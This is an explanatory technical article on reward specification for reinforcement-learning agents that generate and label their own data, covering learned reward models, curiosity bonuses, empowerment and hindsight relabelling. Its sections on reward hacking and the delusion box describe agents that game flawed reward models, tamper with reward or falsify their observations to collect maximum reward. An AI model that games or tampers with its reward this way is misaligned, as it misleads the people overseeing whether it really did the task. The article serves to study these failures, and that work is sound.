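# Reward specification in agents that generate and label their own training data through interaction

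## How an agent comes to train on its own labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns behaviour by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Reward specification means choosing that score so that an agent that earns a high reward also does what its designers want. In chess, the rules provide the score. A kitchen robot and an agent in most open-ended video games get no score from their surroundings, so engineers increasingly use a second learned model to grade a recording of each attempt. The agent then trains on its graded attempts. Because its own behaviour determines which training data exist and sometimes affects their labels, the score may no longer measure what the designers intended.

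### Observation, action, reward

At each step the agent receives an observation (for a robot, typically camera images and joint positions) and picks an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A rollout is one recorded attempt from start to end.

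Training aims at the total over the whole rollout, the return, and not at the next reward alone. The usual definition of the return from step t onwards is

G = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets a reward of 1 at the moment a drawer opens, and nothing otherwise. A robot that needs three steps earns a return of 0.81, and one that needs ten earns 0.39, so the discount favours speed.

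The formula has no term for drawers. The designer's objective is what the people who built the agent want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down, and it affects training only through the numbers R. The standard theory also places the computation of those numbers outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. That assumption is safe for a game score, but someone has to check it for the systems described here.

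### Where the reward comes from

The oldest method is to write the reward by hand. In a simulator this can take one line of code. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated and physical robots, counts a drawer task as done when the simulator's state shows the middle drawer open by at least 54 mm. A real kitchen drawer provides no such measurement. According to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), reward functions "are not naturally available" in most real robot applications, and people must specify them manually. Hand-written rewards can also go wrong even when they are easy to compute. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that spun in circles picking up bonus items and ignored the race track.

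A second method is to learn the reward from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general scheme. A user gives feedback on the agent's rollouts, a reward model (a learned function from observations, and often an instruction, to a reward) fits that feedback, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. The user must be able to recognise success but need not know how to do the task. The paper explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Newer reward models for robots need less feedback on the particular robot because they start from large networks already trained on images and text. *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapts one such network using recordings of real robots, of people handling objects and of simulated manipulation. The resulting model can estimate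 progress, judge completion, or compare two moments of a rollout.

The agent can also compute a reward from its own learning. For example, it might earn reward whenever the next camera image differs from its forecast. Such a reward is intrinsic, meaning that it does not depend on any task, and it requires no human labels.

### One turn of the loop

Before a household robot can try to open the middle drawer, someone or something has to pick that task. A person can type the instruction, or, in a more autonomous set-up, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and produces text) can propose a task from a picture of the kitchen. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a loop of this kind for video games, in which the model is prompted for tasks the agent can probably achieve from its current situation. The designer's objective enters through the wording of the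 instruction or prompt, and parts of it can be lost because the wording is incomplete. For example, an owner who wants the drawer open also wants the handle to stay on. An automatic task setter can also propose achievable tasks that nobody wanted.

The arm then moves under a policy that usually already reflects some of the objective, because most robot policies begin by imitating human demonstrations. In ordinary supervised learning, someone assembles the data before training starts, but here the policy produces it. If the arm never touches the middle drawer, no rollout shows that drawer opening, so no grader can reward it. Similarly, the dataset fills with upper-drawer examples if the arm tends to catch the upper handle.

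The reward model now scores the rollout. Robometer, one of the models in *CriticHack*, takes eight frames and the instruction and returns a probability of success. In other set-ups, the model answers only yes or no and is called a success detector. At this step, the designer's objective is represented only by what the model learned from its training data about how an open middle drawer looks. The score stops reflecting that objective when the frames do not show the relevant fact, or when the model fails to connect the word "middle" with the right drawer. Luo and colleagues show a rollout in which the robot opened the upper drawer and Robometer scored it as highly as one in which the robot opened the correct drawer. A failed rollout that the model mistakes for a success is called a false success.

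The last step is training on the scored attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot makes 100 attempts. In 15 it opens the middle drawer, which is the right one, and scores 0.8. In another 15 it opens the upper drawer, which is wrong, and scores 0.7. In the other 70 it fumbles and scores 0.1. The average is about 0.3. Common training methods make behaviour that scores above the average more frequent and behaviour below it less frequent, so the robot will open both drawers more often and fumble less. This step adds no new information about the designer's objective. The optimiser uses the scores, including the mistaken ones, and the changed policy then produces the next hundred rollouts. The process is a closed loop because the policy produces the data that train the policy, the reward model or both.

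### Frozen, retrained and intrinsic rewards

Loops differ in what happens to the reward while the policy trains.

A frozen reward model stays as it was when training began. It needs no new feedback, and the agent's behaviour cannot alter its weights, but it does not adapt as the policy changes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that isolates the effect. The experimenters froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Without new feedback, nobody could correct the loopholes the agent had found. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of language models, gives the usual explanation. Early in training, high scores go with good work, but strong optimisation pushes the policy towards cases that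 were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

Leike and colleagues recommend retraining the reward model on the policy's new rollouts as they come in. The reward model then keeps up with the situations the agent visits, and the user can spot an exploit and mark it down. Labels from a person who watches the new rollouts add information about the objective, but labels from a model with the same blind spots add very little. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilise their shared errors. Retraining also has the drawback that the agent's behaviour can change the reward function, because its rollouts become training data for the reward model.

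An intrinsic reward changes by construction as the agent learns. For example, if an agent is rewarded for finding images it cannot predict, an image that was unpredictable yesterday may be predictable today and bring no reward. There is no model of the task to freeze or retrain, and the designer's objective enters only through the hope that the agent will learn useful skills while pursuing the intrinsic reward. This can work, but the reward does not measure whether the agent has learned those skills.

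### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward without achieving the designer's objective. They also use many related terms, including reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation, but not consistently.

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy, the reward the agent in fact trains on. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

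J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

that is, if the two rewards put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that pays only for the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but harmless, since it never prefers a worse outcome to a better one. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable: it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, and the owner ranks them the other way round.

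Across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, no proxy is safe in this sense except in the trivial cases where it orders all policies just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. On any finite set of policies, however, non-trivial safe pairs always exist. The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict, since it counts a pair as hackable if a bad swap is possible, even if training would never find it.

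*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking differently, by comparison with a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy and the true reward may diverge by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. Hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy did. This definition fits the Atari collapse well but the drawer robot less well. If the true reward counts only opened middle drawers, a robot that opens more of them has improved even if it also opens more wrong ones. Its behaviour is then not hacking under this definition, though a homeowner might object to it.

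Leike and colleagues also distinguish gaming, where the agent exploits a reward function that rewards the wrong thing, from tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Tampering can target the observation the reward model receives, the feedback used to train it, or the code and memory that hold the reward. Skalse and colleagues regard the boundary as somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other bad behaviour. The practical difference is still large, because a more accurate reward model helps against gaming, while tampering may call for better protection of the reward process and of the people who give the feedback.

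### Two tests for a reward

Two tests, which follow roughly the same division, make it possible to say whether a reward is tied to the designer's objective.

The ranking test checks whether the reward orders the current policy's rollouts as the designer would. It is limited to those rollouts because requiring the right order over all conceivable behaviour would be hopeless. A reward that passes with one policy may therefore fail with a later one, because the robot's behaviour has changed.

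How the reward ranks failures against each other also matters. In the invented example above, every success scores higher than every failure, so the reward would pass a check that only compares successes with failures. But the reward scores opening the wrong drawer far above a fumble, when the designer would rank it no higher, so training makes the agent open the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues found a real case of this, in which a reward model's good accuracy over all rollouts hid how it scored one particular kind of failure.

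A reward setup passes the influence test if the agent's actions cannot change how a given outcome is scored. The agent should still affect its score by doing the task well or badly. A robot can influence the scoring crudely by blocking the camera with its arm. An agent can do so less visibly when its choice of rollouts steers what a reward model learns from people. Theorists have worked out exact conditions under which a learning process allows this influence over scoring. The agent need not intend it, since trial and error reinforces whatever happens to raise the reward.

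A reward can pass either test and fail the other. The agent could not change the frozen Atari model's weights, but the model still stopped ranking rollouts correctly. A constantly retrained reward model may rank today's rollouts perfectly even though the agent can influence its training.

The ranking test requires a ground-truth measure of the outcome, one that does not depend on the learned reward. A rising reward is not evidence that the agent is completing the task, because training raises the reward whether or not it does. Luo and colleagues label each simulated rollout using the positions of the drawers and the contacts between objects, information that is not given to the reward models. The SIMA Team could read the state of the world directly only in its research environments, since commercial games generally do not expose it. For commercial games, the team wrote programs that check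 on-screen text. Where such programs would not work, it collected five independent human ratings per video, because raters do not always agree. With a physical robot, a person usually has to inspect the drawer.

Such measures also have gaps. A count of successes would not show how often the robot opened the wrong drawer, so Luo and colleagues had to define that outcome separately to see it. Outcome data are seldom enough for the influence test. One has to trace who or what produces the labels and from which inputs, and then determine which of those inputs the agent can affect.

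## Curiosity as a reward, and the noisy television problem

A robot rewarded only when a drawer opens gets no guidance until it first opens one by accident. Researchers call such rewards sparse. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that became a standard test case, rewards can be hundreds of actions apart even under perfect play. Designers add an intrinsic reward, which the agent can compute at every step, both to provide more frequent feedback and to make the agent's data more varied. A policy that repeats itself produces near-identical rollouts, which are of little use to a model that trains on them or to people who label clips of the agent's behaviour.

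Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a curiosity bonus in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal, and the only reward from the maze was 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on this reward alone did not reach the goal in any trial. Agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

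### Paying for prediction errors

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early form of artificial curiosity. A "world model" predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and a controller receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong. As familiar situations yield less reward, the controller moves to ones that are still unpredictable, an effect Schmidhuber calls boredom.

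As a formula, the reward for taking action a after observation x and then seeing x′ is

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and f is the learned predictor of those features. The double bars and the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences across all entries.

If φ leaves the image as it is, small irrelevant changes in the pixels can dominate the error, and Burda and colleagues found that agents with this reward did badly in every environment they tested. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration by Self-Supervised Prediction*, wanted features that leave out whatever cannot affect the agent. They learned these features by training a network to predict, from the features of two consecutive images, which action the agent took between them. Drifting clouds do not help with that prediction, so the features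 should omit them.

Burda and colleagues then trained agents on curiosity alone, with no task reward, in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the end of each game from the agent, because that signal reveals information about the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent can get a high score just by trying to stay alive. Scores still rose in most games. With features of the kind Pathak and colleagues use, the curious agent outscored a random one in 75% of the Atari games. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

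So in many of these games, curiosity ranked behaviour roughly as the score would. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers lay out levels so that looking for something new leads the player towards the goal. Kitchens aren't designed to do this. The study also cites exceptions among the games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

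### The television in the maze

Schmidhuber had already identified the weakness of rewarding the controller for the world model's errors. Some parts of the world are inherently unpredictable, so the model keeps mispredicting them however long it trains, and the controller keeps collecting reward. The usual thought experiment is a television that shows random pictures.

Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their games, so they built the thought experiment. They put a television in the nine-room maze, gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random, and kept the reward for reaching the goal. They compared agents with and without the television, using either the action-based features or features from a fixed network with random weights. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran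 long enough.

The action-based features probably didn't protect against this because the agent itself changed the channel. To distinguish that action from a step forwards, the network has to encode the change on the screen.

A small calculation shows why the attraction does not wear off. Suppose the television has 30 channels and shows one of them at random at each step. Code the picture as a list of 30 numbers, with a 1 for the channel on screen and 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" code). The predictor cannot know which channel comes next, and it gets the lowest average squared error by putting 1/30 in every place. It is then off by 29/30 in one place and by 1/30 in the other 29:

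(29/30)² + 29 × (1/30)² = 870/900 = 1 − 1/30 ≈ 0.967

More training cannot reduce this number, but in a corridor that always looks the same, the error falls to zero. If the error starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the total reward over unlimited visits is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, which is less than the agent receives from the television in three steps.

Other ways of measuring surprise give the same result. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, each picture gives a reward of ln 30, or about 3.4, no matter how long the agent watches. The source does not have to be truly random either. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a model or missing information would have the same effect. A household robot might keep getting rewards from a towel that crumples differently each time.

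### Rewards designed to ignore noise

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trace prediction error to four causes: too little data, randomness in the answer, a model that lacks information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the lack of data is a sign of novelty. Their method, random network distillation (RND), therefore gives the predictor a different problem. A fixed network f with random weights turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, trains on the images the agent has seen to reproduce those numbers, and the remaining error is the reward:

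r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

Each picture now always has the same correct answer, so the second network can learn all 30 channels, after which the television produces no bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, one RND agent with no access to the score found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The bonus jumped when the agent picked up an object, but also when it lost a life, so it did not rank events as a player would.

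RND weakens the attraction of noise but doesn't remove it. Static is harder for RND than 30 fixed pictures, because almost every image of static is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave an agent in a 3D maze a noisy television it could watch from anywhere, and RND gave its highest rewards for watching it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to the observations in one room of a four-room maze. The RND agent's success rate fell by about 11%, and it spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as a method that learns by aiming at a goal. RND visited 91% of the possible states and the other method 36%, but the noise had created many of those states.

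Schmidhuber's own solution was to pay for learning progress, meaning the improvement in the predictions:

r = (expected error before the latest update) − (error after it)

On the television, this difference is 0.967 − 0.967 = 0 once the predictor has settled. Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent stopped visiting states where there was nothing to learn. Burda and colleagues objected in the RND paper that such measures take a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

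Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a version that needs less computation. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of this expected old error minus the logarithm of the actual new error. They use an expected error because a comparison with a single earlier version of the model can be negative even when the model has learned something. They prove that, if observation noise is Gaussian, the reward is zero only when the model has learned nothing.

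They tested it in a three-room maze with a wall of flickering pixels, and again with an idle action that replaced the camera image with a random photograph. Their agent reached 7.6% more positions than the next best method, averaged over these two versions and a noise-free one. In a second test, with a simulated car in a valley, adding a noise action reduced their agent's share of states visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. RND's share fell from 45.5% to 28.0%, and the share for the action-based features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Several other methods explored more than the learning-progress agent when there was no noise.

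Another option is to subtract from the prediction error an estimate of the part that learning cannot remove. For the 30-channel screen that part is 0.967, so a correct estimate leaves zero. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) found that agents with this reward explored a small grid world almost as well with a television as without one. But the estimate takes time to learn. When Hou and colleagues ran the method on a set of noisy images, it favoured the random ones for a while, and its reward for both kinds took about 400 steps to fade, compared with about 150 for their own method.

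Information gain measures learning by the change in the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with a probability p(θ) for each possible model θ of the world and updates it to p(θ | D) after seeing data D. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ)), a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Once an agent is sure that all 30 channels are equally likely, the next picture doesn't change its beliefs, so the reward is zero. However, the agent has to maintain a distribution over models, which Hou and colleagues describe as computationally demanding for images.

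Empowerment has nothing to do with prediction errors. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) credits the idea to Klyubin and colleagues, who in 2005 defined it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states of its environment:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, or how many bits of information the next state gives about the action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. Some recent work drops the maximum and uses the agent's actual behaviour instead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) calls this variant effective empowerment.

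A single button that jumps to a random channel gives the agent two options, pressing or not, so its empowerment is at most 1 bit. A remote control with 30 working buttons gives log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher for the television the agent can control than for the random one. But an empowerment reward also rewards a robot for standing where it could open any drawer, even if it never opens the right one.

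| Reward | What it pays for | Long-run pay from the random 30-channel screen |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Being wrong about the next observation | 0.967 a step |
| Random network distillation | Images unlike those already seen | 0, but static can keep paying |
| Learning progress | Improvement in the predictions | 0 |
| Information gain | Change in beliefs about the world | 0 |
| Empowerment | Being able to determine what happens next | At most 1 bit |

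Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. They recommend their method for real-world environments, but they tested it only on image data, simulated worlds and games. A physical robot faces many sources of noise at once, and each attempt takes far longer. Some newer agents, such as SIMA 2, instead get their variety from tasks proposed by a model.

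### Adding curiosity to a task reward

In practice, designers usually add the two rewards together:

r = e + βi

where e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β is a weight. The sum can change which policy is best. Suppose the goal of a maze pays 1 and ends the rollout, the agent needs 50 steps to get there, and the corridors have nothing left to teach. With a discount of 0.99, going to the goal is worth 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61. Standing in front of the 30-channel television for ever is worth β × 0.967/(1 − 0.99), or about 97β. Watching television is then the best policy for any β above roughly 0.0063. In their tests on Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues simply set the weight to 0.01, without tuning it. They also rescale the bonus, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the example shows that a weight can look tiny and still be too large.

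If the bonus lies between 0 and b at every step, the policy that maximizes task reward plus β times the bonus loses at most βb/(1 − γ) of task return compared with the best policy for the task alone. With β = 0.001 in the maze, that limit is about 0.097. Adding the bonus doesn't change which policy is best if the best policy for the task beats every alternative by more than this limit on task return. A designer who does not yet know how to reach the reward will rarely know that margin.

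Annealing means shrinking β to zero during training. At the end, only the task reward counts, so the best policy is the same as it would be without the bonus. Training may still not find that policy, because an agent that spent its early training in front of a television has few rollouts of anything else to learn from. RND partly anneals itself, since its bonus fades as the second network adapts, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes this as a serious drawback. If the bonus fades before the agent finds the task reward, it has no reason to keep exploring. Plain prediction error has the opposite problem, because its bonus for noise never fades unless the designer reduces it.

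Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged throughout. The designer picks a fixed function Φ of the state, such as how close the gripper is to the drawer handle, and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from s to s′. Over a rollout, the discounted payments cancel one another:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

provided that Φ is zero wherever a rollout ends. The total depends only on the starting state, so it raises or lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order alone. A robot that moves its gripper to the handle and away again, over and over, gains nothing by it. An ordinary curiosity bonus does not have this form, since it pays for each surprise and never takes the payment back. But shaping only speeds up learning if Φ points towards the goal, which means the designer must already know roughly where the goal is.

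The way designers count the two rewards over time can also create a loophole. In their RND experiments, Burda and colleagues let the curiosity return continue past "game over", because an agent that loses all future reward when it dies may become too cautious to explore. They warn that if the game score were treated the same way, an agent could collect some points near the start, deliberately end the game, and repeat this indefinitely. They therefore estimate the two returns separately and add the estimates, so that "game over" ends the score return but not the curiosity return.

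### The delusion box

A curiosity reward fails the influence test by design, because the agent's own visits to a corridor reduce the reward it gets there. Designers want this effect, but they would not want an agent to raise its reward by falsifying its observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which kinds of agent would do so if they could.

Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program, which the box applies to the incoming observation. At first the program changes nothing. The agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power. They consider every computable environment that fits their history, weight each by its prior probability, and take the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau assume that the agents have already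 explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P, and not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. When r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%.

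A goal-seeking agent, whose utility depends on observing that it has reached a goal, uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. For the drawer robot, this would be a picture of an open drawer. An agent that gets utility from correct predictions uses the box to show itself something perfectly predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior weight of all the environments that still fit its history h, so its utility rises as it rules environments out. It wrote the box's program, so the most it can learn from the box's output is that its environment contains a delusion box. Many possible environments contain one, and using the box can never reduce the remaining weight below their total. Real observations can reduce it further, towards the weight of the one true environment, and an agent that stayed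 in the box would give up that gain.

Ring and Orseau support this claim with an argument, not a full proof, for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they conclude only that it will not use the box consistently. Their environments are also deterministic programs, in which any surprise carries information. The noisy television problem returns in environments with real randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that an agent that seeks entropy, or unpredictability, gets distracted by noise. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replace entropy with information gain and show that the resulting agent does not count noise as information. Information gain therefore deals with the noisy television problem for ideal reasoners, and the argument against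 staying in the box seems to carry over, since an agent still learns nothing new about the world from its own program.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their findings about self-deception don't show that such an agent would be useful, because it would open the middle drawer when it could learn something from doing so, and then stop.

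*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another remedy, which keeps the designer's goal but has the agent compute its utility from its model of the world rather than directly from its observations. An agent that values open drawers then gains nothing from a picture of one if it knows that the delusion box produced the picture. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with an inaccurate one would fail in much simpler ways anyway, such as picking up a pistol because it believes it is a hair dryer. That is fair for gross errors, but a model that confuses the upper drawer with the middle one could appear competent while the policy trains on its mistakes.

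### Empowering people

Recent work on empowerment often applies it to the people an agent helps rather than to the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a language model to help people write text and code without inferring their goals. The method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation is in text that people have already written, then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose likelihood stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to fill in boilerplate and stop where the person has a decision to make. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, its calculation approximates an upper bound on the empowerment of a continuation.

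This reward also depends on a learned model. The judge may rate text as predictable even when it contains a choice the writer cared about, and the assistant would then learn to make that choice for them.

The objective also depends on whose options it counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* shows that an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* addresses this with an objective that combines the power of many people, now and later, according to explicit fairness conditions. Its designers have to choose those conditions because mutual information doesn't specify how to weigh one person's options against another's.

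## Relabelling failures as successes at another goal

A robot told to open the middle drawer may open the upper one instead. If it is rewarded only for opening the middle drawer, that rollout gets zero reward, the same as one in which the arm never moved. Relabelling changes the finished rollout's goal to "open the upper drawer" and keeps the sparse reward, whereas a curiosity bonus would add a second reward. The rollout achieved the new goal, so the agent can train on it as a success.

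### Hindsight experience replay

Relabelling requires a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal along with each observation so that one network can learn many tasks. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) built the standard method on such a policy. The designer supplies a test of whether a state satisfies a goal, and a function m that maps any state s to a goal that s satisfies. For an arm that pushes a box, m(s) is the position of the box, and the test passes when the box is within a fixed distance of the target.

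One round of training goes as follows.

1. The agent receives a target position g and makes an attempt. It earns −1 at every step at which the box is not at the target. Suppose the box never gets there. Every step then earns −1, which gives the agent no hint about what to do better.
2. The program applies m to a later state of the rollout, such as the last one, and gets g′, the place where the box actually went.
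3. It stores each step twice, once with g and once with g′, and computes the reward for each copy with the same test. Under g′, the last step earns 0 instead of −1.
4. The learning algorithm draws stored steps at random and updates Q(s, a, g), its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

The algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions the agent chose for another purpose. This is valid because a push moves the box the same way whatever the target was.

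Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results when they gave each step four or eight extra goals, picked from states later in the same rollout. Performance fell with more than eight because too few of the stored examples kept their original goal. They tested a simulated arm on pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and picking up a box. The learning algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. A bonus for rarely visited states helped a little, but only on the sliding task. Simple shaped rewards for moving the object closer to the target failed on every task, with or without relabelling. In some of those runs the arm learned not to touch the box, apparently because a push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

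On a physical robot, the pick-up policy succeeded in two of five trials. After the team retrained it with noise added to its observations, it succeeded in five of five.

The simulator supplies the position of the box, so each new label is correct by construction, without a learned reward model.

### Goals the agent sets itself

Relabelling produces training examples for goals that nobody requested, and some agents also choose their own goals before they act. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a compact code that the policy receives and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal.

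The word "self-chosen" can mislead, because in most of the work that Colas and colleagues survey, an engineer specifies both the space of goals (say, all positions on the table) and the test for success (the distance to the target). The agent only picks a point in that space. The designer's objective enters through the space and the test, but neither ranks positions by how useful they are to the designer.

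Agents that set goals as images leave less to the designer. In a 2018 method by Nair and colleagues, a generative model trains on camera images the robot has collected. A sample from the model is an imagined goal, and the reward rises as the code for the current image gets closer to the code for the goal. The designer still chooses the distance formula, but a network has learned the codes from the robot's own images. If the network gives almost the same code to an open upper drawer and an open middle drawer, the reward will hardly distinguish them. The robot's past behaviour can therefore affect how a given outcome scores, which the influence test forbids. Colas and colleagues point out that goals sampled this way stay within the range of what the agent has already encountered, so a robot that has only moved the upper drawer is unlikely to imagine the middle one open.

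Many of these agents favour goals of intermediate difficulty. However, an agent may reach a goal half the time because it has partly learned it or because the outcome depends on luck. Choosing goals by learning progress helps to distinguish the two cases. Luck causes more trouble when the agent also relabels its failures as successes at other goals.

### Correct labels, wrong estimates

Suppose that reaching goal g pays 1 and that every step, including the first, multiplies the value by 0.95. Action A reaches g in one step half the time and otherwise leaves the robot stuck somewhere else. Plan B takes ten steps and always reaches g. The true values are

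A: 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48
B: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so B is better. Now the robot tries A 100 times with g as its goal, and the program stores each try once with the original goal and four more times with the goal the robot actually reached.

| Outcome of A | Original copies | Relabelled copies | Examples labelled g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tries reach g | 50, labelled g | 200, labelled g | 250 successes |
| 50 tries end elsewhere | 50, labelled g | 200, labelled with the other place | 50 failures |

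A succeeds in 250 of the 300 examples labelled g, so it appears to work five times in six and to have a value of 0.83 × 0.95, or about 0.79. The estimate for B stays at 0.60 because B never fails, and the agent therefore chooses A, the worse plan.

Every one of the 500 stored examples is true. The trouble is that a success adds five examples to the pile for g and a failure adds only one, a pattern that Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call survivorship bias. More tries do not help, since the proportion stays at five in six. In general, if A succeeds with probability p and the program adds k relabelled copies, the apparent probability is

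p(k + 1) / (1 + kp)

A is really the better choice only if it succeeds more than about 63% of the time. With four copies, it looks better once its success rate passes about 25%, and with eight copies, about 16%. The error is larger if the robot was aiming at something else during the 100 tries. The data then contain 200 examples of A labelled g, all successes, so A looks certain to work.

This count applies to goals that the robot either reaches or doesn't, such as an open drawer. It doesn't apply to exact positions, because a rollout almost never ends at precisely the commanded point, so relabelling adds no copies for that point. Schramm and colleagues prove that the estimates for the commanded goal then have the right target, provided the network receives the goal the robot pursued and the goal used for scoring as separate inputs. But a neural network also generalises from neighbouring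 goals, and they warn that the bias may persist until the agent has gathered an unacceptable amount of data.

In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that relabelling introduces no bias if each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. This helps to explain the good results with simulated arms. Their counterexample for random outcomes adds an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there for good. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling makes the jump look like a good way to get there. They prove that the method overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to take it every time.

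### Corrections for the bias

*ARCHER* (2018) traces the name "hindsight bias" to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who documented in 1975 that people overstate how likely an event was once they know it happened. According to Schramm and colleagues, ARCHER's remedy is to give relabelled and original examples different weights in training. They argue that the derivation of another proposal, Bias-Corrected HER, wrongly assumes that the chance of each outcome does not depend on the goal in the label. It does depend on the goal in the example above, since A succeeds half the time overall but five times in six among the examples labelled g.

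Schramm and colleagues instead weight each example by the true frequency of its outcome divided by its frequency in the relabelled data. For A, a success gets the weight 0.5/0.833 = 0.6 and a failure 0.5/0.167 = 3. The 250 successes and the 50 failures then have a total weight of 150 each, which restores the true success rate of one half. A real agent does not know these frequencies, so a second output of the network learns to predict the probability that a given goal will appear as a later label. The method also mixes in some randomly drawn goals, because weighting cannot correct for failures that are missing from the data.

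In a simulated traffic task, the agent with ordinary relabelling ran the red light, while the corrected agent waited. For a robot that throws a ball in occasional wind, the correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. A simulated wheeled robot had to choose between a short path that was sometimes blocked and a longer one. It nearly always succeeded with the correction and succeeded about half the time without it. The physical robot reached six goals out of ten with the correction and four out of ten without it, but these are too few trials to draw a firm conclusion. On standard arm tasks without randomness, the correction neither helped nor hurt.

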